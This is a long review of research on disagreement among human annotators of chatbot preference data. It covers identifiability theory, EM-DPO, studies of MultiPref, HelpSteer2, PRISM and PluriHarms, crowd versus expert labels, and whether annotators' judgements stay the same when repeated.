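These results depend on assumptions about how people answer. If an annotator remembers her earlier choice and repeats it to seem consistent, her answers aren't independent and τ comes out too high. If she changed her mind in between, her type wasn't stable, and the formula counts the change as noise. How often annotators do either has to be measured. Saravanan and colleagues point out that the most favourable assumption for anonymous labels is that people with no view choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If those people always picked the longer response instead, a completely indifferent population would seem to prefer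 length unanimously, and the labels would no longer determine even μ.

The simulations can't test any of this, because the researchers generated the data from the same model. They confirm that the algebra is right and that the estimates converge at a reasonable rate.

### Why three responses can reveal more than two

Suppose a developer accepts that annotators differ and wants to know what types there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether she could find out by getting one answer each from an unlimited number of people. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance or style, and that people differ in their weights.

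Anonymous comparisons of two responses cannot distinguish a population split evenly between equal and opposite preferences from one with no preference. Suppose three responses differ only in warmth: cold (−1), neutral (0) and warm (+1). Half the annotators give warmth a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of −3. When the choice is between warm and neutral, 95% of the first half and 5% of the second half pick warm, so the labels split evenly. The same happens with the other two pairs, so the data are identical to those from a population that doesn't care about warmth.

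Suppose people see all three responses and pick the best. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its score. About 47.6% of people pick warm, 47.6% pick cold and only 4.7% pick neutral, even though neutral ties with each of the others in two-way comparisons. An indifferent population would pick each response a third of the time.

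The general result is a theorem from econometrics, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 and Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data. Choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person, under these conditions:

- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
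- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero, so that the data can separate a taste for warmth from a taste for detail.
- The responses a person sees don't depend on that person's weights. Users who rate answers to their own questions would probably break this condition.

Picking the best of three responses is enough, without ranking all three. But the theorem relies on many different sets of three, linked by the same features, so using the same three responses every time won't work. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports a result for rankings of a fixed list. It implies that even complete rankings of just three items can't always identify two types of people.

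The theorem by Chidambaram and colleagues shows that rankings of three or more responses are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Summaries tend to overstate this result. Raheja and Pochhi write that such rankings are necessary, and the original paper's own subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that enough varied two-way comparisons from one person would reveal that person's weights. The number required grows with the number of features, so this could work for a short list of qualities but not for a large reward model.

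They also claim in their abstract that any finite number of two-way comparisons per person is insufficient, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. In the warmth example, two answers linked to the same person would be enough to reveal the camps. A person asked twice to choose between warm and neutral would repeat her answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% for someone indifferent. Two answers may not always be enough, but the impossibility is narrower than they claim.

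### When anonymous pairs are enough

Anonymous comparisons can sometimes reveal differences between groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider a population with exactly two types of people, each following the Bradley–Terry formula with its own scores. They prove that anonymous two-way comparisons among five or more items almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group.

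Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. Four items give six observable vote shares but seven unknowns: three score gaps for each type, plus the size of one group. Five items give ten shares and nine unknowns. The full proof needs algebraic geometry, because having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution. "Almost always" means that a population drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes, as in the warmth example, are one such exception.

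This doesn't contradict Saravanan and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues make strong assumptions about how a person's answers on different pairs are related, while Saravanan and colleagues make none. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, there must be more than one type of person in the earlier A, B, C example, because no single set of scores fits the vote shares. Without that assumption, the same shares could come from a hundred identical people who waver between A and each of the others but always prefer B to C.

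The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the vote shares exactly. Real shares contain sampling error, and separating camps that are nearly opposite would presumably take a very large number of labels. Preference datasets for chatbots rarely include even five responses to the same prompt with many people's votes on every pair.

### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also built EM-DPO, a method for finding the types that uses a standard statistical procedure, expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of types and starts with a rough grouping. The method then alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's labels. Then it retrains each type's policy with DPO on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities.

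Suppose there are two types of equal size and an annotator has given three labels. The first type's policy gives her choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The second type's policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The probability that she belongs to the first type is therefore 0.504/0.564, or 89%. With only the first label, it would have been 67%. Knowing which labels came from the same person lets the developer group annotators with much more confidence.

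In one test of EM-DPO, the researchers gave each simulated annotator one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and collected a single answer from each annotator. Ordinary pooled DPO predicted the choices of the opposed personalities 53% and 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. EM-DPO was right 52% and 55% of the time with two-way choices, and 58% for both with three-way choices. Policies trained with each annotator's true personality known reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices helped, as the theory predicts, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Some of the gain may have come from each three-way choice carrying more information.

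In another test, simulated annotators answered 32 questions each according to national polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for pooled DPO. Training separately on each country's labels reached only 74.0%, so any grouping method could have improved accuracy only slightly.

For developers who need a single chatbot, Chidambaram and colleagues add a step that repeatedly gives more weight to whichever type is losing the most. In the polling test, this cut the largest loss of any group from 3.18 under pooled DPO to 1.73, on the scale of DPO's own reward. They note that real preferences probably lie on a continuum instead of in a few types, and that expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor grouping if it starts from a poor one.

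### Datasets without annotator identities

Many of these remedies cannot be used with a dataset that lists only prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses. If several people labelled each pair, a researcher can count how often they disagreed, but without repeated answers from the same people she cannot tell whether the disagreement is noise or a lasting difference in taste. To go further, she has to assume something like two Bradley–Terry types, and she may not be able to test that assumption with the labels.

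Publishers could preserve much of the missing information with little effort. They could assign each annotator a random number, which would link that person's labels without giving a name or any demographic details. They could also keep full rankings, like those made by the InstructGPT contractors, because splitting a ranking into shuffled pairs removes the link between choices that one person made together.

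Repeated questions and a "no preference" option have to be included when the labels are first collected. Numbers identifying each annotator are still useful without them. For example, a researcher could see that certain people keep picking the shorter answer, but not how reliably any of them would make the same choice if asked again.

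## Studies of labelled data: how often annotators disagree, and why

In a few preference datasets, several people judged each pair. Researchers have used these datasets to measure how often annotators disagree and to look for the reasons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, either calling it a tie or saying which response was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. For each pair, three to five crowdworkers in the United States rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, rather than comparing the two directly. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

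The researchers counted a pair of responses as split if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

These rates depend on what the annotators had to judge and which data the publishers kept. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests, and many of its splits were over refusals, which hardly came up in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's creators had removed the pairs with high disagreement from the public version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them back, so they found more splits than they would have in the public version.

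### Reasons for a split

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to go through a numbered list of factors, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. The annotators disagreed about which was better, which is understandable because neither response is wrong and people differ in how much help they want choosing a necklace.

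Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
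|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which reasonable reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
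| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justified refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to say that the task was impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | Whether a response was wrong, or how much it mattered | 14% | 24% |

The researchers report that more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. If so, it is harder to dismiss disagreement as noise, because collecting more labels won't make people agree about how long an answer should be.

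The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The coders were the researchers, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They could also see how two responses differed more easily than why an annotator chose one of them. If two responses differ mainly in length and the annotators don't much care about length, the labels will still split, and a coder will write down "verbosity". Requiring at least one annotator to have a significant preference makes complete indifference less likely, but one confident annotator and three unsure ones would meet that requirement.

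Some of the rows do fit the view that disagreement is noise. An annotator who missed a false statement, for example, would probably change her label if someone pointed it out. About a fifth of the splits come from underspecified prompts, which are a different problem. Two annotators may want the same kind of answer and disagree only about what the user meant. A clarifying question would then help more than modelling each annotator's tastes.

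### How reward models score split pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models treat split pairs differently from the rest. They trained one set of models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on the majority's choice for each pair, and another set from the same model on every annotator's label separately. They then looked at the gap between the two scores in each of 500 new pairs from each dataset. A model that had learned where people disagree should give split pairs a small gap.

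The score gaps on split pairs were similar to those on pairs where the annotators agreed. For example, one model was trained to predict a single combined HelpSteer2 rating for each response. Its average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Where most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

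Another test checked whether a small score gap could be used to predict that people might disagree. It compared randomly chosen split pairs with randomly chosen agreed pairs and measured how often the split pair had the smaller gap. Chance would give 50%. The ordinary reward models, including two much larger public models that scored the MultiPref pairs, gave between 40% and 49%.

This is unsurprising for the models trained on majority choices, since a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. It is more surprising for those trained on every label, since an even split in the carpet example would bring the fitted gap to zero. But a reward model usually has to score new pairs from the text alone, and these models seem to have learned which features annotators tend to prefer but not which ones they tend to disagree about.

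The researchers got better results from a model that gives each response an average score and a spread, and is trained to match the proportions of annotators who gave each verdict. This model identified the split pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices as well as the ordinary models did. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues did so 55% and 57% of the time, but predicted choices much less accurately. The text of a pair of responses therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree, but these models extract only a little of it.

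Replacing the reward model with a language model that compares responses doesn't solve the problem. The judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that split annotators and 73% of those they agreed on, compared with 43% of ties. When one response in a split pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18% of the time.

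### Crowdworkers and experts

Annotators might also disagree because they come from different groups. MultiPref recruited both crowdworkers and experts, and assumed that people within each group don't vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August preprint by an independent researcher, tested that assumption and found that the two experts labelling a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha found similar figures on MT-Bench, a benchmark that both its creators and recruited experts had judged. Those two groups differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

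A reversal rate of 9.2% could arise even if experts and the crowd did not differ. Suppose all four annotators came from a single population in which each person independently picks the better response 82% of the time, with no ties. Among the pairs on which the two annotators in each group agreed, the groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. The rate also depends on which pairs the researcher includes and how disagreements within a group are settled. When Jha used all 10,461 pairs and tried several rules for settling these disagreements, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

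Jha has some other evidence that the groups differ. Three language-model judges all agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha leaves the cause open. The judges' choices may reflect some of the crowd's preferences, but the gap could also appear if the experts' labels were less consistent.

Another of Jha's results is some evidence against the noise defence, which predicts that disagreement will be most common when two responses are close in quality. Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs into thirds by the gap in overall quality between the two language models. The crowd's and experts' verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the least closely matched. However, a strong model can write a poor answer, so two responses may be close in quality even when the models are not.

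Despite the disagreements between annotators, crowd and expert labels ranked MultiPref's six language models in the same order. On MT-Bench, which ranks a different six models, the creators' and recruited experts' labels also gave identical rankings. A defender of pooling would expect this, because errors in both directions average out over thousands of comparisons.

Jha shows that this was partly luck. Switching from one group to the other moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the MultiPref models were less than one point apart. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of this would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost 100%.

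Jha suspects that reward models are more affected by disagreements between annotators than rankings are, because they train on individual labels, but did not test this. This may be too pessimistic, because a reward model has to generalise across similar pairs, so scattered disagreements partly cancel, as they do in rankings. A consistent difference between the groups, such as experts preferring shorter answers, would not cancel, and the reward model would learn the hired group's preference.

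### The choice of responses

Annotators can disagree about a feature of the responses only if the responses they see differ in it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a developer's language model writes only secular replies, annotators will never have a chance to disagree about whether the reply should be religious.

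The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 prompts about everyday uses of a chatbot and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four responses. Two expressed opposite extremes of a range of values, the third fell between them, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from economic and physical security to self-expression.

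In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle of both dimensions, but a substantial share fell towards each combination of extremes. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average positions were secular and self-expressive, a region that included only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four responses by the usual random sampling, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

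Datasets made in the usual way therefore probably understate how much people differ in their values, though the survey may overstate it, because the researchers chose responses that would bring out such differences. Some of the spread is also due to chance, because each person answered only about fourteen questions across the two dimensions together. Even identical people choosing at random would scatter around the middle, and some would land in each corner.

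Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. The survey of 15,000 people was separate. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can estimate much better how a population divides than they can from four labels. Annotators explained 44% of their judgements in writing, which is better evidence of their reasons than a researcher's guess from the text.

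PRISM covers more countries but can't be used to measure disagreement in the same way. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked participants to write their own prompts, including some about their values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. An anonymous number links each rating to the person's other ratings and a detailed profile.

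As Jha points out, no two people in PRISM rated the same item. Researchers therefore can't use the dataset to find out how often two people disagree about a response, or whether people in one country would disagree about a pair of responses that people in another agree on. If Brazilians gave lower ratings than Germans, the reason might be that they had stricter standards or that they asked harder questions. PRISM is more useful for studying what one person likes across several conversations.

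Before the conversations, the participants also rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Most thought factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered a lot, with averages between 86 and 89. They were much more divided about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with how people later rated real responses.

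### When several answers are acceptable

An annotator who picks one response may also find the other acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Making annotators choose between the dates will produce a winner and a loser even if most of them would accept either.

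Chua and colleagues collected judgements from 20 Malaysians on 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people read each prompt with three responses and could mark any number of the responses acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers argue that pooling hides this agreement by reducing several acceptable answers to a single winner.

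The participants accepted 65% of the responses they read. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more with majority approval, so the 79% reflects how lenient the participants were and does not show that the runners-up represented a shared cultural perspective. The instructions said there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged leniency. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

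The study also overstates how much pooling discards. A reward model scores every response, including the runner-up, and two responses that people like about equally should get similar scores. The policy stops producing the runner-up only if developers later train it with a weak drift penalty.

Results like these can support either side. If most people would accept both responses, a chatbot that always gives the more popular one will disappoint few of them, and counts of disagreement overstate the harm. But someone from Sabah might accept 1957 as an answer and still feel, after hearing it every time, that the chatbot had left out her state's history.

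### Witnesses and voters

Whether a developer should average out a disagreement also depends on why it asked annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between annotators who supply evidence and annotators who exercise authority. Annotators' judgements count as evidence when they are in a position to know something, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. Annotators have authority when their judgements count because they belong to a representative sample of the people the chatbot affects, and Coyne thinks they should have this role when the question is whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy.

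Pooling works well when annotators are judging a fact, such as a dose. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. The argument that disagreement is noise applies here, because the dissenters are wrong and nobody loses anything when the majority outvotes them.

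Coyne says averaging also makes sense when annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at. In his main example, InstructGPT, the developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In such a project, a label that differs from what the developers wanted is by definition a mistake.

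Pooling is harder to justify when annotators represent a community. If the developer wants to know whether people find a joke offensive, the answer is the share who do, and a majority label discards that share. If the annotators are voters, majority rule may be a fair way to decide, but that requires a moral argument. The argument is easier to make when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, and a group that disagrees with the majority on every question can't expect to win any.

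This distinction doesn't settle disagreements over style, which are the largest class. Coyne would mostly leave style to the developer, since it is the developer's product and no user has a right to a particular tone. On that view, users who want shorter answers have no grounds to complain about a wordy chatbot. A developer might still want to know that its customers are divided, because it could offer them a choice.

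Coyne also suggests that unclear instructions can cause disagreement. The InstructGPT contractors had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the wording didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the public. Two careful annotators could agree on what each of these required and still give different labels because they had applied different ones. Clearer instructions would remove that kind of disagreement.

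A little evidence suggests that pooled scores work better on questions of fact. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the predictions of a popular public reward model was 0.80 for the 44 pairs whose prompt had a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 pairs whose prompt had several. The test was small, and three people's guesses are a poor substitute for a poll, but the result is what one would expect if pooling is better at combining evidence than at representing differences in taste.

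### Whether a disagreement would last

Each of MultiPref's four annotators judged a pair only once, so its splits could come from firm differences or from wavering.

Knowing why annotators seem to have disagreed does little to show whether their preferences are stable. Someone who chose the long answer about necklaces may always want that much detail, or she may have been in less of a hurry that day. Written explanations have the same weakness, since people can give a sensible reason for a choice they wouldn't make again.

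## Repeated measurement: whether judgements stay the same

"Changing preferences" can mean at least five things. The table illustrates each with the carpet question, where an annotator first chose the short answer over the long one.

| Kind of change | What might have happened | How to detect it | Evidence for chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | She still prefers the short answer but misread it the second time | Repeat the question after a short gap | Some, but mixed up with the next two |
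| No view | She doesn't care, and picks one because she has to | Offer a "no preference" option | Mostly inferred from erratic ratings |
| A changed mind | She has since ruined a carpet with bleach and now wants warnings | Compare repeats after short and long gaps | A few small studies, mostly of related choices |
| A shifting population | Newer users want longer answers than earlier users did | Ask fresh samples of people about the same pairs every year | Almost none |
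| An influenced user | Months of long answers have taught her to expect them | Assign people to chatbots at random and compare what they want afterwards | Early experiments |

Unlike noise, a change of mind doesn't average out, because the old labels are simply out of date.

Asking the same question twice can't separate noise, indifference and real changes of mind, since each can produce a different second answer. Comparing shorter and longer gaps between the two answers helps, provided even the shortest gap is long enough for people to forget their first answer. Noise and indifference should cause about as many reversals after a week as after a year, while real changes of mind should cause more after a year.

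### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most direct test so far. Participants submitted questions they had asked ChatGPT. A language model answered each question twice, once with access to stored facts about the person and once without, and the person said which answer they preferred. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

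Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time would repeat herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so about one label in five would go against the annotator's own usual preference. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. With only 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Even so, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because of that difference, which left them with 291 of 821 usable judgements.

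These results can't show how much disagreement is persistent. The formula for that subtracts people's disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other, and the latter can't be measured here because everyone judged answers to their own questions. Borrowing that figure from the InstructGPT study doesn't work either. Its contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time, which is less often than these ten people disagreed with themselves, so the formula would give a negative variance.

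*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured both agreement between people and people's agreement with their own earlier labels, although the task was to identify techniques of social influence rather than to state preferences. Annotators labelled the same items before and after a long round of other work. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between different people it was 0.32 before and 0.33 after, and people's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44. Some of the disagreement between people was therefore persistent, but they disagreed with themselves roughly four-fifths as much as they disagreed with others. This supports the argument that disagreement between annotators is noise, although some annotators may have changed their labels because they had got better at the task.

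People can be inconsistent within a single sitting, too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants to talk to four language models. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants are unlikely to have changed their minds in a few minutes, so most of the mismatch is probably noise, tied ratings, or a difference between what ratings and rankings measure.

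No study appears to have asked people to compare the same pairs of chatbot responses again several weeks or months later. The nearest substitute is *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a different kind of choice. It studied computer scientists who used an AI agent that writes reports on research papers. Before writing, the agent proposed about eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of these users returned to four of their old questions and chose actions again.

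The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well users' new choices predicted their old ones. The score balances missed selections against false ones and is averaged over selected and rejected actions. In the main study, random guessing scored about 0.50 and users' new choices scored 0.67. The language model GPT-5, given a user's past selections, scored 0.66 on the same questions, so it predicted users' choices about as well as they did themselves. Individual users ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, partly by chance, because each had only about 32 choices to repeat.

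Users also wrote down their reasons, and some of these suggest that the changes in judgement were more than noise. One user wanted a report to open with definitions of fall detection because this suited the intended audience. Five months later, the same user rejected the idea because they were now the only reader and already knew what a fall is. The user's purpose had changed, though their taste in reports may not have, and the two choices look contradictory if the label doesn't record the purpose. A developer could handle this case better by asking what the report is for than by discounting the older choice.

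Over a longer period, people's general descriptions of what they want seem quite stable. The PRISM participants wrote a few sentences in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements in 2025, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Still, 47% chose to edit their statements, usually by a small amount. When the researchers sorted the statements into themes, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

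This is evidence against rapid drift, but it is weaker than the 92% figure suggests. People tend to agree with their own words when shown them, and the participants who came back may have had more settled views than those who didn't. General statements can also stay the same while particular choices change. Someone may want "clear and honest" answers in both years but change her mind about which of two answers is clearer. The original PRISM study is consistent with this, since it found a weak link between participants' priorities and their ratings.

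### Answers from people without a view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some survey questions about politics correlated weakly with their earlier answers to the same questions. He thought many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

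Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that preference datasets have the same problem. They say developers should check that the labels reflect preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are more worried about political, moral and emotional subjects, where annotators may have no view or may form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

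They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts that were similar in meaning and rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

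These percentages don't show how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the person had rated two different responses and given them different scores, as annotators should. In the other 65 pairs the responses were identical, and in 44 of those the same language model wrote both. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many people rated identical responses consistently, so the 44 can't be converted into a rate. In one robustness check, they count 43,933 pairs in PRISM instead of 683 at the same similarity cut-off, and find 55% of them inconsistent. The larger pool probably consists mostly of different responses to a single prompt, because PRISM participants often rated four at once.

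The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For instance, they expected people to rate a request for a graphic story about children abusing a cat as more harmful than a milder version. By their detailed count, about 106 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. These ratings matched the researchers' view of harm but still seem to count towards the 240.

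The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. In 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (17%), the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Those ratings are hard to defend as a considered judgement, although the first reactor prompt's average rating was 15 points higher than the second's, so many readers may have seen a real difference between the two. On a harmless pair about where executives at Goldman Sachs went to university, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

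### The 44 repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated an identical response from the same model at least 15 points apart. The most striking is a person who saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by their likely cause:

- They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, where they could see no plausible basis for a preference.
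- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. One person rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- Four (9%) looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- One (2%) seemed to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

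The researchers included only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% is a share of 44 unusual cases and doesn't show how many labels or annotators overall lack a real preference. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they inferred people's states of mind from the content of the conversations.

That interpretation is somewhat circular. The researchers put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the non-attitude category because they could not imagine a stable preference about them. They then treat the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, although they had used content to choose the category. Only four of the 44 cases involved political or moral values, the subject that worries them most, and they classed none of these as non-attitudes.

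Some of the repeats may not have been true repeats either, because the researchers matched the prompt, the response and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation. A reply such as "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips" deserves a higher score after good advice than after bad. In every turn after the first, PRISM also showed participants two responses from the same model, so a few people may have been rating two copies of the same text side by side.

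Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Someone paid to rate dozens of responses may hardly look at where she puts the slider for "Hi there!". Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. But an annotator can pass an attention check and still rate greetings carelessly. Carelessness and indifference affect the reward model in much the same way, as long as the annotator's errors go in both directions equally often.

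### Whether inconsistency is biased

The most important claim in PluriHarms is that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average. PluriHarms also reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

However, they measured consistency here without repeating any measurements. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. A low ratio means someone rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

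Suppose Ann gives 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while Ben gives 10 to a question about recognising its signs and 95 to a request for methods. If their other ratings are similar, Ann gets the lower ratio and counts as more consistent. Yet both might give the same ratings if they rated the prompts again, and Ben has arguably read them more carefully. The 13-point difference may therefore show only that people who treat a whole subject as dangerous give higher harm ratings than people who draw distinctions within it.

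The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how those counts produce 18.6%. They also don't report what happens when they drop a random half of the annotators, which would probably change the verdict on some prompts where annotators are almost evenly split.

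Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels in this way would improve a reward model. Filtering could make the model worse by removing people like Ben. Their claim that some labels reflect no preference is plausible, and sixty years of survey research supports it. They have not shown how common such labels are in preference data, or that these labels bias the result.

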